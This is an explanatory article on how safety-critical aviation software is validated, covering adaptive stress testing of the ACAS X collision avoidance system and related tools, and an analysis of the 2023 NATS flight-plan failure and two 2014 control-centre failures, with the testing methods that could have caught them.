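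A simplified example shows the form of such a result. Two aircraft are level at the same height, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Assume that:

- the pilot starts within five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more;
- the aircraft then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute or more;
- the other aircraft stays level.

After 11 seconds the vertical gap must exceed 100 feet. If the aircraft cannot come within 500 feet horizontally before then, an NMAC is impossible, whatever their headings and speeds. If the other aircraft also climbs, the proof no longer applies, and the advisory may or may not be safe. In a game-theoretic version, the other aircraft may make any manoeuvre within set limits. Its guarantee is stronger but will hold in fewer situations.

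*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that proof methods scale poorly, so the proofs about ACAS X used simplifying assumptions and covered only simplified models or parts of the system. Also, when an attempt at an automatic proof fails, this does not show that the property is false. Methods that search for failures, such as adaptive stress testing, can handle the full simulator but generally cannot prove that no failure exists.

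Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the ACAS X table using much less memory, but a network only approximates the table and could give a different advisory in some states. Verification tools can check a property over a whole range of inputs. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below.

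Many networks consist of units that either pass a value on or output zero. For any fixed pattern of which units pass values on, the network is a linear function that a tool can check exactly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so the tools have to rule out large groups of them at once. A successful proof covers only the stated property and range of inputs. It does not show that the advisory prevents a collision or that the position estimate fed into the network is correct.

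### Aircraft without recorded encounters

The radar recordings from 2007 and 2008 included few, if any, unmanned aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that the model would suit unmanned aircraft only if controllers handled them like other aircraft and the unmanned aircraft responded in the same way. Even then, their climb and turn rates would probably differ. More data on existing traffic would not solve this. An extended version of the US model drew on more than 500,000 flight hours, according to Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation*, but those hours came from aircraft already flying.

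For new aircraft types, analysts build hypothetical models from performance data, planned routes and the few test flights available. For air taxis, they have relied on expert judgement, which can strongly affect the resulting risk ratio. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 1% in head-on encounters and 10% in slow overtaking ones. If experts expect overtaking to account for a tenth of the NMACs that would occur without the system, the overall ratio is 1.9%. If the true share is half, the ratio is 5.5%, and running more simulations with the experts' model would not reveal the error.

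## ACAS X: searching for the most likely failures

A risk ratio of 1.48% means that some near mid-air collisions (NMACs) still happen when both aircraft carry ACAS X, but it does not show how they happen. The developers needed to examine these encounters to learn which were unavoidable and which came from faults in the logic that needed fixing. Lee and colleagues, members of the ACAS X validation team, looked for them with adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable sequence of events that makes a system fail.

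### Whether, how often and in what way a system fails

A tester changes a simulated system's surroundings through disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvres. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab distinguish three goals for such tests:

- Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure.
- Most likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability.
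- Failure probability estimation measures how likely it is that any failure will occur.

One system can fail more often than another even if its most likely failure is less probable. Suppose system A can fail in only one way, with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per encounter, while system B can fail in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Falsification would show that both can fail. A's one failure is 1,000 times as probable as any single failure of B, but B fails ten times as often overall, once in 100,000 encounters.

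*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound applies to each failure separately and does not limit their total probability, as system B shows.

Falsification alone is often too easy. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Similarly, an aircraft flying level can suddenly climb into another passing above it. A search for any failure may return thousands of such cases, so adaptive stress testing also accounts for their probability.

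### How the reward favours probable failures

The search algorithm acts as an opponent of the collision avoidance system. At each time step t, it chooses a disturbance xₜ, and the simulator moves the aircraft and calculates how probable that disturbance was in the current state sₜ. The algorithm learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many sequences and increasingly favours choices that led to a high total reward. For a complete encounter, this total is

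G = Σ ln p(xₜ | sₜ) + R, if the encounter ends in an NMAC

G = Σ ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − d, if it does not

where R is a constant of zero or more, and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among encounters that end in an NMAC, the most probable one has the highest total.

The table compares two failures and one harmless encounter, each lasting four steps, with R = 0 and distances in feet.

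| Encounter | Probability of each step | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden dive | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0001, 0.5 | −11.3 | NMAC | −11.3 |
| Gradual turn and descent | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | −7.6 | NMAC | −7.6 |
| Ordinary flight | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.8 | Miss by 800 ft | −802.8 |

The gradual manoeuvre scores highest. Its probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times that of the sudden dive (1.25 × 10⁻⁵). Ordinary flight is more probable than either, but it scores far lower because of the penalty for missing.

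The miss distance also guides the search before the algorithm has found any failure. A miss by 800 feet scores better than one by 3,000 feet, so the scores show which encounters are worth varying. Once the algorithm finds an NMAC, distance no longer affects the score, and only a more probable path can improve it.

### Searching through random seeds

The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program. Lee and colleagues could give it inputs and read its advisories, but they could not inspect its internal state or set it to a chosen state, and many search methods require one or the other.

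They got around this by controlling only the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The algorithm supplies a new seed at each step, so the list of seeds determines the whole encounter. To return to the situation at step 12, the algorithm restarts the simulation and replays the first 12 seeds. The system under test can therefore remain a black box, but the simulator around it can't be a complete black box because it has to output the probability of each disturbance.

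The algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, stores the sequences it has tried as a branching tree. Each run has four stages:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, the algorithm follows seeds it has tried before, or occasionally adds a new one.
2. When it reaches a sequence that is not in the tree, it adds a branch.
3. It completes the encounter with random seeds, which produce disturbances at their natural rates.
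4. It calculates the total reward and updates the average for every seed along the branch.

In the first stage, the algorithm has to balance seeds that have worked well against seeds it has hardly tried. It chooses the one with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to this point in the encounter, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed there, and c sets the weight of exploration. Lee and colleagues used c = 100. Suppose one seed has an average of −300 after 50 tries and another has −340 after five. With N = 55, their scores are about −272 and −251, so the algorithm tries the second seed again despite its lower average.

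The algorithm also limits how many seeds it tries at each point. For ACAS X, the limit was set to 0.5 × N^0.85 after N visits, or about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Without this limit, the algorithm might try a new seed on every visit and never identify the promising ones. Seeds with similar values produce unrelated disturbances, so the effect of one cannot be used to predict the effect of another.

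The algorithm also keeps the best complete encounter from all its runs. Engineers can replay its seeds to reproduce the failure exactly.

### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues first searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, both equipped with the same ACAS X prototype. The starting positions came from the US encounter model, and each search had 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. The algorithm controlled how the pilots flew before they received an advisory. The pilots then complied perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first advisory and three seconds for later ones. Their turns and speed changes remained random.

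In 18 of the 100 encounters, the best path ended in an NMAC. Plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in the same computing time, even at the longest time tested. The 18% is the search's success rate and doesn't measure how often ACAS X fails in service, because the starting positions were likely to lead to an NMAC and the algorithm then steered the aircraft towards each other.

In the other 82 searches, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the encounter contained no reachable NMAC or the algorithm had missed one. The Stanford AI Lab lists this among the field's open problems, because nobody has a good way to say how safe a system is when a search finds no failure. When a random sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it does not apply here because each run depends on the earlier ones.

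The two-aircraft failures fell into several groups:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilot responded, so one of them started to climb from below the other.
- One aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast.
- A pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the response delay and only then complied.
- Two aircraft were about to pass at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other.

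Most NMACs had several causes. One such NMAC was a corner case in the wider sense because two aircraft turned towards each other, one changed its vertical rate twice before the advisory, and they crossed in altitude during the response delay.

The team then searched 100 encounters in which three aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre. Each search used 1,000 runs, and 25 of the searches found an NMAC. Some of these NMACs were probably unavoidable, such as one in which an aircraft had a second aircraft below it and a third descending from above.

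Other encounters revealed a weakness in coordination, which works through messages between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two neighbours normally stays level while the others pass above and below it. But in these encounters, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, so they flew at the same vertical rate and converged.

Lee and colleagues report that the TCAS and ACAS X teams already knew about this problem and were working on it, so the search did not discover a black swan. It did produce specific encounters on which to test a correction.

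The developers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier to handle sudden manoeuvres, but this would have caused more alerts in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues considered these cases even rarer than in the model, because real pilots receive a traffic alert first and the simulation left out its effect. They reported their findings to the development team, and the results became part of the certification case. RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

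### Looking for encounters that TCAS handles better

A collision avoidance system that is safer overall can still perform worse in particular encounters than the one it replaces. This concern had already slowed the correction of the TCAS reversal logic. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not.

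The method runs two simulators side by side, one with each system, and gives both the same seeds. The total reward is

G = Σ (ln p₁ + ln p₂) + A − T

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the disturbances in the two simulators. A is R if the ACAS X simulation ends in an NMAC and −d₁ if it does not, and T is defined in the same way for TCAS. The best result is therefore an NMAC with ACAS X and a wide miss with TCAS. Because the TCAS miss distance keeps adding to the total after ACAS X has failed, a less probable encounter can win if TCAS does much better in it.

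The two simulations start out identical, but once the systems give different advice, the aircraft are in different situations and the same seed may produce different disturbances. Part of the difference in outcome can then come from the disturbances rather than the advice.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions with 3,000 runs each and kept the ten best paths from every search. They then swapped the two systems' roles.

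| Search | Paths kept | Paths with an NMAC | Starting positions involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

They found it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures, in line with Monte Carlo studies that showed ACAS X to be safer, but the difference is weak support for that conclusion. If the search could make both systems fail equally easily and all 67 paths were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The paths are not independent, since up to ten come from one starting position. The number of starting positions that led to failures, 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, is better evidence, but it still measures how easily the search succeeds rather than how often accidents happen.

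In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 4,200 feet per minute. ACAS X told both to level off, but they could not do so before crossing in altitude. It then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which now brought them closer together. In the parallel simulation, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues connect such cases with ACAS X's tendency to alert late, which also reduces unnecessary alerts. They judged all 28 paths to be rare in operation, and in one case it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

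The reverse search found a different weakness. Two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed vertically. By the time the pilots responded, the advice was out of date. TCAS reversed it, but the pilots' delay made the new advice out of date too, and the aircraft crossed three times before the NMAC. ACAS X advised the pilots slightly earlier and did not reverse its advice. Its better tracking may have helped, because both systems must estimate the other aircraft's vertical rate from altitudes reported in steps of 25 feet.

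### Flight plans that confuse a trajectory predictor

The same method can test software that does not deal with other aircraft. A flight management system turns a list of waypoints into a path for the autopilot. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the part of a commercial system, still in development, that calculates this path.

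The algorithm chose up to 12 waypoints and the winds for a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The predictor needs a complete flight plan, so the algorithm chose all the waypoints before running it. A turn counted as a failure if its stated length and the product of its radius and angle differed by more than 10 feet. Moss and colleagues also changed the reward to include the size of the error, so a severe failure could outrank a more probable one.

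They gave each method 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The total of 4,394 overstates the adaptive search's advantage. After finding a failure, the algorithm varies it to make it more probable, so many of the later failures differ only slightly. It found its first failure about twice as early as plain Monte Carlo did, but this compares a single experiment with each method. The adaptive search also found some failures that plain Monte Carlo did not. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predictor extended a turn about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

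It is less clear whether such flight plans would occur in practice. An expert set the distribution of waypoint distances and directions, and only the winds came from observations. Many failures involved two identical waypoints in a row, which Moss and colleagues describe as possible but unlikely. Routes from the navigation database produced no failures. To judge the danger, engineers would have to run each case through the full flight management system, with the aircraft's motion and guidance included. The team passed the cases to the developers and proposed using the method alongside the tests that certification requires.

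### Hostile aircraft against a learned separation system

The tests of ACAS X had at most three aircraft. Guo, Brittain and Wei extended the approach to dense traffic in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*. They tested a neural network trained with reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart by giving speed advice. Thirty aircraft flew along two crossing routes, and every 12 seconds each could slow down, speed up or keep its speed.

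In the first experiment, one, two or five of the aircraft were hostile. A second neural network controlled them and received a reward for bringing them close to other aircraft, with the full reward at less than 3 nautical miles. The table compares hostile aircraft controlled by this network with hostile aircraft that acted at random. It gives the average number of aircraft in conflict per simulation, over 200 simulations.

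| Hostile aircraft | All conflicts, trained | All conflicts, random | Among tested aircraft only, trained | Among tested aircraft only, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

With one or two hostile aircraft, training made the search much more effective. With five, random behaviour caused almost as many conflicts as the trained network, so the separation system was fragile enough that its failures could be found with little searching. When Guo and colleagues also simulated aircraft that had lost communication and flew at constant speed, the trained network caused more conflicts than random behaviour in 11 of 12 combinations.

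In another experiment, with no hostile aircraft, the search varied the lowest and highest speeds that all aircraft could fly. The worst setting it found led to an average of 5.40 aircraft in conflict, compared with 1.60 when it varied only the lowest speed. A narrower range of speeds leaves the system less room to separate aircraft, which may explain part of the difference.

The reward in these tests does not include the probability of the disturbances, so the tests are a form of falsification and cannot show how often a conflict would arise. Real pilots do not adjust their speed to cause a collision, although a faulty system might behave similarly by accident.

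### From one failure to many

A search for the single most probable failure can miss other kinds of failure. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that it may settle on a local optimum, a failure that is more probable than similar ones but not the most probable overall. Repeating the search from different starting positions helps, as the ACAS X tests show, but the ten best paths from one search may still be variants of the same encounter.

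Newer methods try to sample the whole range of failures in proportion to their probability. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, to generate disturbances that cause failures. On five test problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, its samples matched the true distribution of failures more closely than those of the comparison methods.

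*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports one comparison in which such a model's samples covered about 80% of the failures that Monte Carlo simulation had found. The failures it missed involved very rare sideways movements. When coverage was wider, more of the samples ended without a failure. Measuring coverage this way requires a set of Monte Carlo failures, which would take many more simulations to collect for a mature collision avoidance system because its failures are much rarer.

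The original method is also still in use. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applies it to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, using a deep neural network as the search algorithm. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adapts it to ships. Katz and colleagues list further uses in self-driving cars and language models.

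### How the simulator limits the search

The ranking of failures is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and the search would not reveal an error in them. In the earlier example, one step of the sudden dive had a probability of 0.0001. If pilots actually made that manoeuvre 100 times as often, the probability of the whole encounter would rise to 1.25 × 10⁻³, and the dive would replace the gradual manoeuvre as the most likely failure.

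Lasting disturbances cause a similar problem. Suppose a strong gust has a probability of 0.1 in any second. If the model draws gusts independently each second, ten gusty seconds in a row have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If a gust instead has a 90% chance of continuing into the next second, the same ten seconds have a probability of about 0.04. A search with the independent model would treat a fairly common event as almost impossible.

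The values that Lee and colleagues report for their encounters, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, are probability densities, which apply to continuous quantities like vertical rate. This value therefore does not mean one encounter in 200 million billion. Densities also depend on the units of measurement. Changing from feet to metres multiplies the density of every step by a constant, which can change the ranking of two encounters if one lasts longer than the other.

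The search could not find some kinds of failure. The sensors in the ACAS X tests had no noise, so the algorithm could not combine a late manoeuvre with a wrong altitude reading. The simulated pilots always complied after their delay, so no choice of seeds could have produced a crew that disobeyed until the end, as one did at Überlingen. To look for this kind of failure, testers would have to make compliance one of the disturbances and estimate how often pilots disobey.

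The definition of failure also limits what a search can find. A search that counts only NMACs or losses of separation misses poor decisions that happen to end well. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), human assessors noted six failures to ensure separation in exercises where no aircraft lost separation.

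## Flight data that stopped control centres in 2014 and 2023

The tests of ACAS X looked for collisions. Control centres also depend on software that prepares the flight data that controllers use, and this software can fail without aircraft coming close together. On 28 August 2023, one valid flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for most UK airspace. Aircraft stayed safely apart, but the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people.

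NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK, investigated the failure, and its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel. The panel published its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The software passed flight plans on, or stopped, without human intervention.

### How one flight plan stopped two systems

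A flight plan describes a route as a series of waypoints (places with short codes) and the airways between them. Airlines flying in Europe send their plans to EUROCONTROL, which adds the waypoints along each airway and forwards the plans to the countries concerned. In the UK, a message switch passes them to a processor called FPRSA-R, which finds the part of the route in UK airspace and sends it to the system that supplies controllers' screens.

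Each plan reaches the processor with two lists of waypoints, the airline's original and EUROCONTROL's longer version. The processor finds the UK entry and exit points in the longer list, then looks for the same codes in the original. Airlines do not have to name the exit point, so if it is missing, the processor tries the next waypoint along the route, then the one after that.

The plan that caused the failure was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. For the Channel crossing, the airline had named only an airway and the waypoints at its two ends. The table lists the steps of the search as NATS describes them.

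| Code | Place on the route | In the airline's list? |
|---|---|---|
| APSOV | Entry to UK airspace | Yes |
| SITET | Exit from UK airspace | No |
| ETRAT | Next waypoint after the exit | No |
| DVL | Deauville, the waypoint after that | Yes, but meaning Devil's Lake |

DVL is the code for both Deauville in Normandy and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The airline had listed Devil's Lake because the aircraft was due to pass it early in the flight. The processor compared only the letters, so it treated Devil's Lake as the exit point from UK airspace. The aircraft would pass Devil's Lake almost six hours before the entry point.

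The processor could not extract a route between these two points. It raised a critical exception, an error after which a program cannot continue, and entered maintenance mode to keep wrong data from reaching controllers. The backup, which ran the same software, took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way. The second shutdown came less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

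A duplicate code alone would not have caused this. The CAA's panel estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share their codes with others. It lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The route included two waypoints with the same code, both outside UK airspace, one before the entry and one after the exit.
- The later waypoint was close to the exit.
- The airline's plan named the earlier waypoint but not the later one, which appeared only in EUROCONTROL's version.
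- The airline's plan did not name the exit point.

NATS counts six conditions because it splits some of these in two. Each condition is ordinary, so the plan was a corner case in the wider sense. French Bee had flown between the same cities before, but the exact track varies from day to day.

### Why recovery took almost six hours

The failure began at 08:32 local time. The system behind the controllers' screens stored four hours of flight data, so controllers did not lose their information at once. But stored plans go out of date as flights change their times, routes and levels. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the processor handled about 800 an hour at busy times.

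To keep traffic within that limit, NATS restricted UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60 and finally to 30. Staff exempted some flights when they could handle them safely.

Meanwhile, engineers kept restarting the processor. The message switch held each plan in a queue until the processor acknowledged it, but the processor shut down before it could acknowledge the French Bee plan. Whenever the two systems reconnected, the switch resent the plan and the processor stopped again, as each was designed to do.

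An operator had created a separate queue to hold messages back, but it worked only on new ones. The engineers believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complex fault in the processor.

It was a public holiday, and the engineer qualified to restart the hardware was on call at home. He reached the control centre at Swanwick, in southern England, at 11:47. NATS did not contact Frequentis Comsoft, which made the switch and the processor, until 12:39. Within about 20 minutes, the company's engineers had recognised that one message was arriving repeatedly and told the operator how to isolate it. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

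FlightGlobal reported NATS's estimate that airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. The CAA estimated that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of over three hours affected about 95,000, and shorter delays affected at least another 300,000. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### Whether testing could have found the fault

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that no reasonable test before entry into service could have identified this case. They pointed out that the processor had handled over 15 million plans in five years without the case arising. NATS had also run more than 400,000 test plans on the 2021 version of the software. Some contained duplicate waypoints in other arrangements, but none met all the conditions.

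Fifteen million plans without a failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the rule of three, it shows only that the failure rate is probably below

3 / 15,000,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per plan.

The record was compatible with a rate of three failures per 15 million flight plans. NATS's processor handles about 3 million plans a year, so that rate would mean a shutdown every 20 months. The 400,000 test plans add little evidence against it, since at that rate there is a 92% chance that they would contain no failure.

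The relevant record was also shorter than five years, because Frequentis Comsoft rewrote this part of the software in 2021 for a new airspace design. The rewrite left out a check later in the process that NATS had not known existed. In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the French Bee plan through the original software from 2018. That version made the same mistake about Devil's Lake, but the check detected that the result was nonsensical. The software then sent the plan to staff for manual handling and continued processing other plans.

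Only plans processed since the rewrite are evidence about the software that failed. If traffic was spread evenly over the five years, the rewritten software processed between 5 and 8 million plans, which raises the upper bound to between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁷.

Before the 2021 rewrite, the software could have received such a plan without stopping. This also undermines an early statement by NATS, which said in September 2023 that it was "certain" nobody had filed such a plan before, because the processor and its backup had never failed together. NATS still maintains that the earlier versions never received one.

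The design documents covered this case, which is a stronger objection to the claim. NATS wrote a guide for the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, on how the processor should extract the UK part of a route. The company acknowledged that the guide described the missing rule, which would have made the processor ignore duplicate waypoints before the entry to UK airspace. However, NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement, and the programmers missed this one because the code was more complex than they had expected. In Aven's terms, the people who wrote the guide knew of the danger.

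The panel expected the manufacturer to test this function and NATS to check it before accepting the software. Including duplicate waypoints in a test would not have been enough to expose the fault. If the airline's list had included both Devil's Lake and Deauville, the software would have found Deauville first because it starts at the end of the list when looking for the exit.

A tester therefore has to ask when the missing rule would change the result. It would do so only if the airline's list omits the exit point and the next code the software finds belongs to a waypoint before the entry point. A tester who works backwards from the rule is led directly to a plan like French Bee's.

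### What combinatorial testing would have covered

In combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, the tester lists the parameters that might matter and the values each can take, then builds a test set that includes every combination of values for any t parameters at least once. Ten parameters with two values each have 1,024 possible combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values.

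The method works well when failures depend on only a few parameters. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that no failure in the systems they studied depended on more than six.

Suppose a tester of the flight plan processor had chosen four parameters:

- the position of the duplicate that the airline lists (before, inside or after UK airspace);
- the position of the duplicate that only EUROCONTROL's version lists (before, inside or after UK airspace);
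- whether the airline lists the exit point;
- whether the airline lists the next waypoint after the exit.

These give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. French Bee's plan had the values "before", "after", "no" and "no". For each level of coverage, the table shows the smallest test set and the chance that it includes French Bee's combination if the tester chooses at random among equally small sets.

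| Coverage | Tests needed | Chance of including the fatal combination |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 9 | 25% |
| Three-way | 18 | 50% |
| Four-way | 36 | 100% |

With these parameters, four-way coverage would certainly have exposed the fault, using 36 plans instead of 400,000. But the result depends on how the tester describes the problem. If each of NATS's six conditions is a separate yes-or-no parameter, there are 64 combinations, and the smallest four-way test set contains 21 of them. The fatal combination requires all six conditions, so the set has only about a one-in-three chance of including it. The processor could still have run all 64 in about five minutes.

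Choosing the parameters is harder than running the tests. A tester who varied the aircraft type, speed, altitude and length of the route could achieve four-way coverage without including a duplicate code. The design guide identified duplicates as a possible problem. But whether the airline lists the exit point matters only because of how the search algorithm works, so the tester also had to know the algorithm. NATS said that examining the supplier's code was not its responsibility, so Frequentis Comsoft was much better placed to design these tests.

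### What deliberate faults would have shown

In fault injection, a tester introduces an error, such as a corrupted message or a wrong value inside the program, and observes how the system responds. The tester does not need to know what might cause the error in service. For the processor, it would have been enough to make the software calculate an exit before the entry for one test flight plan.

This would have stopped the processor and then its backup in the 2021 software, whereas the later check in the 2018 software would have sent the plan to staff. Running the same test before and after the rewrite would have shown that the check was missing, even if nobody had thought of Devil's Lake.

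Testing the bad plan with the processor connected to the message switch would also have exposed the repeated resending that delayed recovery. Ordinary plans would not have revealed the resending, because the processor acknowledges them and the switch then removes them from the queue.

NATS's investigation suggests that nobody ran such a test. In 2018, engineers tested the tool that monitors and restarts the processor but did not consider what would happen if the processor and its backup were both in maintenance mode. In August 2023, the tool could not control them in that state.

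Fault injection does not show how often an error will occur, and testers still have to choose which errors to introduce. But the 2023 failure was so disruptive mainly because of how the system responded to the error. Perhaps nobody would have predicted this particular flight plan, but testing could probably have found the weakness, because a tester could have introduced an impossible route without knowing how one might arise.

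### Two simpler failures in 2014

On 30 April 2014, a flight plan for a U-2, an American reconnaissance aircraft that flies at very high altitude, disrupted the control centre for the Los Angeles area. The FAA said in a public statement that its software had treated the aircraft as a low-altitude flight and tried to find it a route clear of all other traffic below 10,000 feet. This used so much memory that it interrupted the processing of other flights. The FAA then changed the system to require a specific altitude in every plan.

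The failure at Swanwick on 12 December 2014 involved a server that combines flight plans with information from controllers, such as clearances. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reported the results of an enquiry that NATS and the CAA set up jointly. According to The Conversation's *Air traffic control failure shows we need a better approach to programming*, the server should have allowed up to 193 workstations to be in use at once, but the limit in its software was 151, and it failed when the number reached 153. A second server with the same software then failed in the same way.

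Computer Weekly's *Nats failure down to bug from the 90s and redundant code* quotes the enquiry's finding that the fault had been present since the system entered service in 2002. Airlines cancelled 120 flights and delayed 500, affecting about 10,000 passengers, according to The Register's *NATS ignored previous recommendations* (2015).

Both failures were edge cases, and the right way to look for them was boundary testing, which tries the largest, smallest and missing values of each parameter. One test with 193 workstations would have exposed the Swanwick fault, which went undetected through twelve years of ordinary operation, presumably because controllers had never used that many workstations at once.

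### When stopping is the safe response

Engineers often design safety-critical software to stop when it cannot verify that its output is correct. NATS gave the panel several reasons for designing the processor this way. A wrong route could mislead a controller, and the software could not determine whether an error affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose any message, because later messages update earlier ones. According to NATS (2015), the enquiry into the Swanwick failure had also accepted that reducing traffic was an appropriate way to preserve safety.

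Shutting down also has risks. As the stored data goes out of date, controllers may receive calls from aircraft they have no information about, and entering plans by hand introduces mistakes. Nobody reported a safety incident caused by the 2023 failure, although 5,592 flights operated in UK airspace that day. This is good evidence that staff managed the traffic well, but one day provides very little evidence about the risk of a rare accident.

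The panel concluded that the design should have let the processor quarantine the bad plan, setting it aside and continuing with the others. NATS had argued that the software could not hand the plan to staff because the error stopped it from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. But the later test showed that the 2018 version could hand the plan to staff, so the limitation came from the 2021 design.

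A threshold could address the concern about wider errors. The processor would set aside a single bad plan, hold any later messages about the same flight and alert staff. It would shut down only if several plans failed within a short time. At 800 plans an hour, about 13 arrive each minute, so three failures within a minute would suggest a general fault. The French Bee plan arrived four hours before the aircraft was due to enter UK airspace, so staff would have had plenty of time to deal with it by hand.

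### The limits of software diversity

The processor and its backup had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds. This separation protected against hardware failures, which the backup was mainly meant to handle. But both ran the same software, which made a common-mode failure possible. An alternative is software diversity, in which different teams write the two systems' programs.

NATS uses diverse software for radio and radar, but told the panel that the cost of developing, integrating and checking it was a major obstacle elsewhere. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of an air traffic provider that used diverse software for flight plans.

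The benefit of a backup program depends on how often it fails on the same input as the main program. Suppose each fails on one plan in 15 million. If the failures were independent, both would fail on the same plan about once in 225 trillion plans. If one in ten of the plans that stop the main program also stops the backup, both fail on one plan in 150 million. At NATS's traffic levels, that would mean a complete shutdown about once every 50 years instead of once every five.

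As Butler and Finelli argued, nobody can assume that separately written programs fail independently. Two teams working from the same design guide might both miss the rule about duplicate waypoints, especially if it is hard to program.

The system could have prevented the second shutdown more simply by not sending the backup the flight plan that had stopped the main processor. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have built this in. Keeping the 2018 software on the backup would also have worked for this plan, but that version lacked the changes for the new airspace.

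### Recommendations and progress

NATS's own investigation made no recommendation about testing, beyond continuing to apply its existing methods. The panel disagreed. Among its 34 recommendations, it asked NATS to:

- review how it checks software, including whether its suppliers test enough;
- explain which of its systems have diverse software and which do not;
- match the availability of engineers to air traffic demand instead of planned maintenance.

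The panel also criticised the CAA's oversight. In 2021, the CAA audited 22 of the 88 changes that NATS notified. It audited neither the original processor nor the 2021 rewrite, because it considered them unlikely to introduce significant safety risks. The failure caused no safety incidents, so the CAA was right by that standard. The panel therefore recommended that the CAA also consider how much airspace capacity a failure would remove when choosing which systems to audit.

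NATS first added filters to catch plans with the same characteristics. On the night of 18 September 2023, it installed a permanent fix that stops the search for an exit from going back past the entry point. It has also updated its documentation on how the processor and message switch interact, and has begun preparing training exercises involving several departments.

The correction removes this fault, but a different one could still stop the processor. In July 2024, the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure the processor keeps running when errors occur that nobody has specified. NATS plans to replace the processor in 2030, 15 years after an earlier target date.

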